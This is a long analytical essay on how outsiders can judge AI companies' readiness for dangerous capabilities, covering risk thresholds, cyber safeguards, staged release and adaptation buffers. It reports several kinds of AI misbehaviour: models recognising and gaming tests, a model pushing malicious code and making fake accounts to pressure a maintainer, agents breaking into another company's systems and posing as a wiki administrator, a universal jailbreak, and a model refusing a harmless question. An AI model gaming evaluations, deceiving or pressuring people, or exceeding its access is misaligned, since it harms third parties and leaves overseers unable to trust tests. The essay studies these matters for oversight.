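In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate on the central estimate, but a reader could easily have thought Anthropic was much further from its threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section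 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. METR's staff studied results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

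The estimate is too uncertain to show which side of 2.0 the company is on. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that requires taste or judgement may have sped up less. The threshold does not specify how sure Anthropic must be before it acts. A company that waited until it was sure would probably act late, while one that acted at the first sign might impose expensive safeguards unnecessarily.

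In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its public share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

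Anthropic's wording is defensible, because its policy counts expectation as well as observation, and a company that wants safeguards ready in time has to act on forecasts. The statement also carries some weight because it appears in a securities filing, and misleading investors is illegal. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation about models that do not yet exist. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the threshold had been met in the summer, when the company told the public it had not.

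Cotra's argument also suggests how much faster people would have to check the work at the threshold. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, and better methods depend on experiments as well as labour. For AI to double the overall rate of progress, Cotra reasons, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. On a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times, because new ideas get harder to find, and informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. These numbers are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a safety team that works at its old speed has about a day to review what used to be two weeks of research.

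Anthropic plans to use AI for some of that review. It intends to log all critical development work and have models search the logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that Claude also reviewed the company's assessment of the risk from its models. AI review may well catch mistakes that tired people would miss. But if the danger is that a model might deceive its makers, a similar model is a poor choice as the only reviewer.

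### OpenAI and "critical" cyber capability

OpenAI's models neared the top of its cyber tests even faster. One common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into prepared computers and find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December the company began to plan as if every new model might reach its "high" level of cyber capability, which it defines as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody has yet fixed, or to give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

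A "critical" model could find and exploit such flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion.

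"Cannot rule out" means that the tests no longer gave OpenAI enough reason to believe Astra lacked the capability, not that Astra had it. Treating that result as a warning is sound practice, because the alternative is to assume a model is safe until somebody proves otherwise. OpenAI also deserves credit for telling the public within a day.

The speed is also a concern, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a critical model is still in development. They should therefore have been in place before 6 August. An outsider judging whether OpenAI was ready would ask who had access to Astra that week, how well the company had protected the model against theft, and which work it stopped after the result. The answers matter more than the announcement, just as it mattered more whether anyone repaired the weaknesses found in Crimson Contagion than that they were found.

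### Safeguards that outsiders can test

Safeguards should be easier to check than capabilities, because a tester can try to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's refusals. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the safeguards it released.

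Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure suggests that the company is honest but that its monitoring was weak. An inspector would probably have found the gap much sooner by submitting some forbidden requests each month and counting how many the classifiers caught.

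Even working safeguards may fall short of what the company thinks the danger requires. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models well enough to withstand attackers backed by leading states, and prevent any employee, including the chief executive, from misusing a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

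That argument has some force, since the harm from AI depends on every company's models. But Anthropic's earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level once they crossed a threshold, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence is uncommon in a close race. A reader who sees that a company has "met its threshold and applied its planned safeguards" might reasonably think the safeguards are adequate, when the company may have concluded only that they are the best it can manage while its rivals keep going.

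### When a model knows it is in a test

Most of these judgements assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 30% of the time, and that an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 76%. If an unsafe model can recognise half of the tests and always passes those, it will pass 65% of the time overall, and a pass raises the chance that the model is safe only to 59%. If it recognises every test, a pass gives no reassurance. A pass can therefore lose most of its value as evidence without any change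 in the score.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good results are harder to trust than its bad ones. Misbehaviour when the model could have behaved well shows that it can misbehave, though testers still have to check whether it may have treated the situation as a game. A company can partly address the problem by studying ordinary work as well as tests, since it has records of millions of real tasks. It can also hide the signs that reveal a test, but this gets harder as models improve, and a realistic test can be dangerous.

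### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

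In the institute's follow-up of October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, staff replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a questionnaire about ethics would have given the wrong idea of how it would act. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may come partly from better conduct and partly from better recognition of tests, and the replays alone can't establish how much is due to each.

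The incident also raises doubts about whether evaluators are ready. The institute had good reasons for its set-up, because a test without internet access may miss what a model can do online, and safeguards can hide a model's underlying ability. But together, these choices left the model's own restraint as the main protection for people outside the test, and that restraint was one of the things in doubt.

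OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, during an evaluation. It brought in METR, the security company CrowdStrike, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to help examine the incident. In another case, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and posed as its administrator in some edits. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's computers in the other. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either. As companies give evaluators more access to unreleased models and secret research, evaluators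 become more attractive targets, so they need a readiness assessment of their own.

### Who checks the company

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve it. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusion. The trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements.

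A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The November announcement should therefore make external review compulsory, but it may not, because Anthropic based it on future models and could argue that no current model qualifies. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and will show which reading Anthropic adopts.

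So far METR has worked under weaker terms. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the company made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

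The November assessment gave METR far better access, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, since a full account of how AI speeds up research might help other developers do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing text served each purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress should subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

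METR also depends on the companies in some ways, and acknowledges that they give it access and free use of their models. But it has published two reviews criticising Anthropic's reasoning, which an evaluator under the companies' control would be unlikely to do.

Employees are another check on a company, and sometimes only they know what to look for. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with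 METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about them, and a researcher can break a rule for good reasons. Outsiders who haven't seen the investigation's findings can't decide between the accounts, but they can ask whether the company had given its staff a clear, protected way to tell an evaluator something unwelcome. If it had, the dispute would probably have been easier to settle. Anthropic's policy includes anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees, though no public case has yet tested how well these work.

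The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Independent experts graded them using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

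After an earlier edition, Google DeepMind objected that the index did not take account of all its safety work. That is a fair complaint about any grade based on published evidence, because a company with good secret safeguards looks the same as one with none. The index also shares a weakness of the national indices, because a high mark for sharing information can make up for a low one for existential safety. It also gives credit for promises, so a company could have earned a better grade for its framework in 2025 and still have failed to notice a broken classifier in 2026.

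### Signs of readiness an outsider can look for

- The company has said in advance which test result would make it add safeguards or stop, and it has kept to that when the result came. But it may have redrawn the threshold while the model was still in training, so the old versions of the policy need reading as well.
- Outside testers got the same version that customers use, with enough time to attack it. A test that ends without a jailbreak shows only that a few experts failed in a few weeks, and thousands of users will keep trying for months.
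- It reports its own failures promptly. A company with poor monitoring will have fewer failures to report, so a short list can mean either good safeguards or bad detection.
- It has held back a model. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release its stronger "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but it was not slowing development broadly. A model that never goes on sale can still speed up research inside the company, where the threshold for automated research matters most.
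- Its safety staff disagree with it openly and keep their jobs. Silence is much harder to interpret, because the people who disagreed most may already have left.

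## Releasing a capability in stages while readiness is in doubt

A company or government that cannot tell whether a recipient is ready for a capability can release it in stages. It can start with a few trusted users, watch how they get on, and widen access only if they cope. Each decision can then rest on what happened at the previous stage instead of on one large forecast. Drug makers similarly try a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. Staged release helps only if somebody has decided beforehand what would count as coping, and can go back a stage if the result is bad.

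### Letting society and AI adapt together

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the company lost control of the timetable in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

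The quiet nine months could mean that society had coped with GPT-2, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. If it was too weak, the trial revealed little about how society would cope with a stronger one.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to see what AI does and to write rules for it, and would let society and AI adapt to each other while the stakes were still low. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI also has a financial interest in making it, because it earns its money by releasing models.

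OpenAI now stages its releases by capability and user. On 1 September 2026 it said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But because Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber attacks, only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. A model can therefore be widely available for tasks such as writing letters while its ability to break into computers is still restricted, provided the safeguards that separate the two hold.

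Holding back a capability does not by itself make anyone readier for it. Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that people concerned with AI safety have focused too much on changing what models can do and too little on changing the society that receives them. As Gandhi and colleagues summarise the argument, limits on models will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards.

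Bernardi and colleagues trace the causes of a harm and look for places to intervene. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals, for example, the police can make the crime riskier, the hospitals can install software fixes faster, and good backups can shorten the disruption when an attack succeeds. Only the police measure depends on finding the criminals, and none of the three requires control over the model they used.

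### Adaptation buffers

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which people can build defences. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she describes the idea, was a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the models and building in safeguards.

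Toner's objection starts from the observation that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets much cheaper. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to keep a fixed ability away from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

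She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about the traces in the soil of any large enough plot of land. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear controls have avoided this problem because bombs still depend on enriched uranium. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts this physical bottleneck with AI. Even with that advantage, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

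Toner thinks keeping new models private for some months or years is valuable because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts lengthen it too, since people can start work as soon as they clearly see a capability coming. She says the time could be used for protective equipment, outbreak monitoring, screening of DNA orders and help for the operators of critical infrastructure, though she says she isn't an expert in biological or cyber security. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, and well over a year of it has now passed.

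She also acknowledges that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, she would not "particularly like our chances". She doesn't think buffers help much with AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but not to machines more capable than themselves.

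### How long a buffer lasts

Falling prices give a first estimate of when a task will fit a given budget. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs C dollars today will cost C ÷ 13^t dollars after t years, and will reach a budget of B dollars after ln(C/B) ÷ ln 13 years. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost less than $1 after about 2.7 years.

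The result depends heavily on what an attacker can afford.

| Cost of the task at first | Attacker with $10,000 | Attacker with $100 | Attacker with $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Affordable at once | 11 months | 32 months |
| $100,000 | 11 months | 32 months | 54 months |

An organised gang can easily spend $1,000 on an attack, so its potential victims gain no time to prepare while prices fall. Falling prices matter much more for how many amateurs can join in, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be so dangerous because so many people would have the means to make them.

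The 13-fold figure is also an average, and the price in Epoch's own example fell much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, and at that rate a cost of $1,000 would fall to $1 in about 19 months. But these are prices for answering test questions, and somebody who wants to release a pathogen also needs a laboratory, materials and some manual skill. AI may do little to lower the cost of those.

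More importantly, a low price does not help an attacker if every company selling the capability refuses to supply it. Attackers can get round refusals by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The buffer before open models match closed ones has been much shorter than 2.7 years. In 2024 Epoch found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, and in October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months.

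The two estimates can be combined because, theft aside, an attacker has to wait until somebody has published a capable model and running it is affordable. With a lag of three months and a starting cost of $1,000, a gang with $10,000 would wait three months and an amateur with $100 would wait eleven. The industry's warnings are closer to the gang's three months. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories still hoped to use what they called "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

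Defenders can use only part of the buffer between when a capability appears and when amateurs can use it. If the buffer is 32 months, hospitals that hear about the capability six months late and need two years to replace their old computers would finish with two months to spare. With a three-month buffer, they would have to start 21 months before the capability appeared.

### Claude Mythos Preview

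In spring 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could hack at the level of a nation state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Instead of selling the model to the public, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defence. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

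The model had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic disclosed, however, that more than 99% of them were still unrepaired. Some of this backlog was unavoidable because the search had only just finished, but repairs also take much longer than discovery. A model can find flaws in hours that a volunteer maintainer then needs weeks to check, repair and send out, and a hospital may take months to install the fix. Glasswing should therefore be judged by how many flaws have been removed from users' machines rather than how many the model has found.

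The same model's attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, is easier to judge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) reports that the model, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Strength is an exponent, so a key that took 2^128 steps to break would now take 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so the attack was found when it could do little harm. If Anthropic had waited until anyone could use such a model, the first person to find the attack might have kept it secret.

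As access to strong models has widened, their safeguards have also blocked some harmless requests. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, that Anthropic's Fable model had refused a mundane question about his rental contract as if he were planning a cyber attack. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but people monitoring a staged release should count such refusals as well as attacks, because safeguards that block too much keep help from people who need it.

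### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who receives them, so it can only stage the release by changing the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyber attacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

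Moonshot gave up some performance voluntarily, and other developers could copy the method. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters less if an attacker can try again. If every failure were due to chance, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Some failures must come from missing knowledge and would recur, but someone with the weights could train that knowledge back in.

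Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the first release. That is hardly enough time to discover whether criminals have found a use for a model, though it is enough to notice embarrassing answers. By 3 December, the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

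An assessor who claims readiness has to say who will receive the model. With open weights, that is everyone with enough computing power, now and later, and no assessor can inspect that group. It includes many people who would use the model well, such as researchers who want to examine it and hospitals that cannot legally send patients' records to a foreign company. Everyone in the group also keeps the model if its maker goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Despite these benefits, a developer who publishes weights is deciding for every country, including the least prepared.

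### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have also released knowledge in stages. On 2 December 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

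Three days later the companies explained themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to this kind of cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

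The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked the companies to pause this research. The companies announced no pause and argued that laboratories outside the United States can also do it. If they are right, the buffer lasts only until someone else repeats the work. The official warning may also have shortened the buffer by revealing that there was something to find.

Anthropic has been consistent about what it publishes. It described the attack on HAWK, a scheme nobody used, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common cipher. It also released papers on possible weaknesses in two quantum-resistant algorithms, though none was serious enough to make anyone abandon the algorithms. The flaws it withheld affect systems people rely on today. This policy is sensible because publishing a flaw does most harm when many people depend on the broken system and cannot replace it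 quickly.

Secrecy has still caused problems, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, without these details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. A bank's security chief had little more than the word "significant" to help decide how much to spend on the change.

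Organisations can still move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, suggests that the episode has made agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any particular algorithm. An inspector can test this by timing how long an organisation takes to replace one algorithm on a trial system. However, replacing an algorithm will not protect encrypted messages that an enemy has already recorded, if the flaws let the enemy read them.

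### When one stage is a poor guide to the next

Suppose a company gives a model to 1,000 trusted users for a month and none of them misuses it. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the misuse rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of users, or 0.3% a month. If the company then opened the model to 100 million people, that rate would mean 300,000 misusers in the first month. The number could be even higher, because the company picked the first thousand users for being trustworthy. The trial is much better evidence about accidents and poor answers, which trustworthy people also encounter.

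A stage can also differ from the last one in a way that nobody thought important. The United States exploded a thermonuclear device in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so the test could not reveal the mistake about lithium that made Castle Bravo's yield more than double the prediction two years later. Nielsen recounts that the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, though the death toll is disputed.

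Going back a stage is often harder than it looks. A company can switch off a model it runs itself, but by then its customers may depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained about losing a familiar chatbot that the company restored it to paying customers within days. A hospital that had rebuilt its emergency department around a model would have a much stronger reason to object. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a model should therefore limit how heavily anyone relies on it during the early stages.

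Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks staged learning will fail where it matters most, because he expects several fundamental disagreements about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause in development now. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, an organisation that works on the alignment of superintelligence. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim the number is precise and uses it to stress that these disagreements are unresolved.

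According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the essay names four skills that would be enough for such a system: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from people, and planning with other AI agents. Irving considers these very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gave his reasons for distrusting evidence from earlier stages. Today's evidence comes from models that are weaker than people in many ways, working on tasks that people can still check. Once models surpass human ability, their supervisors may no longer understand what they are rewarding, and none of the existing data comes from that situation. A model that cheats in small ways today might attempt something much larger if it discovered that it could succeed. Irving has already seen good behaviour fail to carry over from one task to another. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind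 trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they then taught it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

Some people who have worked with Irving are more hopeful than he is. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued at OpenAI around 2018 that good behaviour would spread to new situations as models grew. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, pointed out that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a far more capable one would surely understand that a rule against racism covers poems. Rohin Shah of DeepMind has argued that companies mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for them to learn to take over the world. Irving replied that a plan lasting years can consist of week-long steps. He conceded to Reed that better models probably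 do generalise better, but thought companies should not rely on this as much as they do.

Reed's point is the best of these replies because people can check it. It predicts that each generation of models will carry its good conduct into unfamiliar work more reliably than the one before. If that does not happen, there is a strong reason to stop. Improvement would be encouraging, but the trend would still have to hold beyond the range in which anyone has measured it, and Irving doubts that it will. He does not think the question is unanswerable, though. Resolution is looking for an answer in small experiments designed to reproduce a superhuman model's difficulties, and in mathematical models of how weaker systems could supervise stronger ones.

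His argument is much weaker against the staged release of a tool for finding software flaws. That danger changes gradually as more people use the tool and models get slightly better, and defenders can learn something from one bad month before the next. His argument applies mainly to losing control of systems more capable than people, where Toner also doubts that adaptation will work. In those cases, the danger may begin before public release. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet soon afterwards, and were hacking other companies by July. A plan that starts with trusted customers doesn't cover the months when only the developer has the system.

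### Who counts as prepared

Withholding a capability protects people only if defenders get it before attackers do. A large software company on the list for early access can find and repair its own flaws. A water utility in a poor country probably isn't on the list, runs older software, and will face the same attackers when the buffer, the period of restricted access, ends. One reader told Toner that the buffers were "truly unjust". New Zealand's experience with muskets gives that complaint some support, since the worst killing seems to have happened while only some tribes had guns.

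Early access for a few can protect everyone else if they share what they make with it. When the maintainers of a widely used operating system repair a flaw, a utility that uses the system gets the repair without needing access to the model. The utility still needs someone to install the repair, and software written for one country's tax office or power grid may have no maintainer with access. A fair scheme would therefore use some of the time before wider release to help those without early access, by paying engineers to install repairs and by looking for flaws in the software that poorer countries depend on.

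The other half of the objection is about who draws up the list. Anthropic chose its partners, OpenAI chooses its trusted testers, and both consulted one government about the cryptographic flaws. That government includes the NSA, which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A ministry in Jakarta that uses the same cryptography has to trust the agency to help fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. Gusterson's complaint about nuclear weapons applies here too, because those who already hold a power tend to mistake having it for proof that they are fit to have it.

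The holders can fairly reply to part of this that somebody has to go first, because giving everyone access on the same day would include the attackers. But that doesn't mean a holder should choose alone or in private. A company could publish what an organisation must show to qualify, such as how quickly it installs security fixes and how it screens the staff who would use the model. An organisation that was refused would then know what to fix before applying again. The company could also let an outside body hear appeals, and set a date by which it must either widen access or explain why it hasn't. National teams that already respond to cyber attacks could apply on behalf of hospitals and utilities too small to do so themselves.

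## Deciding whether to wait when the verdict is uncertain

Indices, inspections and staged release can reduce doubt about a recipient's readiness, but somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead or wait. How much an assessment helps with that decision depends on its accuracy and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose that 30% of recipients are ready for a capability, and that a test passes 80% of the ready ones and 40% of the unready ones. Out of 100 recipients, 24 ready and 28 unready ones pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a recipient is ready from 30% to only 46%, and a fail lowers it to 12.5%.

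A test result is useful only if it could change the decision. If going ahead brings a benefit B when the recipient is ready and does a harm H when it isn't, and waiting does no harm, it makes sense to go ahead when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the chance of readiness. If the harm is half the benefit, p has to be above one in three. A government should then wait if it has no test result, and go ahead after a pass. If the harm equals the benefit, p has to be above 50%, and the government should wait whatever the result. If the harm is only a tenth of the benefit, it should go ahead even after a fail. This test can change the decision only when the harm is between one seventh and six sevenths of the benefit.

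Many of the harms people fear from AI are far outside that range. If the harm is ten times the benefit, a recipient needs a 91% chance of being ready. To reach that, it would have to pass five independent tests of this quality, and tests are rarely independent. For example, two separate assessments of countries' preparedness before Covid-19 agreed closely, and both predicted deaths poorly. A single test could be enough if it passed no more than about 3% of unready recipients.

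Waiting is not free, however. People go without the benefits in the meantime, and some of them die.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to weigh the harm of waiting against the danger of AI. Some writers compare building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people in every kind of ability, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. A healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette, but the patient will die without treatment and has to weigh one danger against another. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard.

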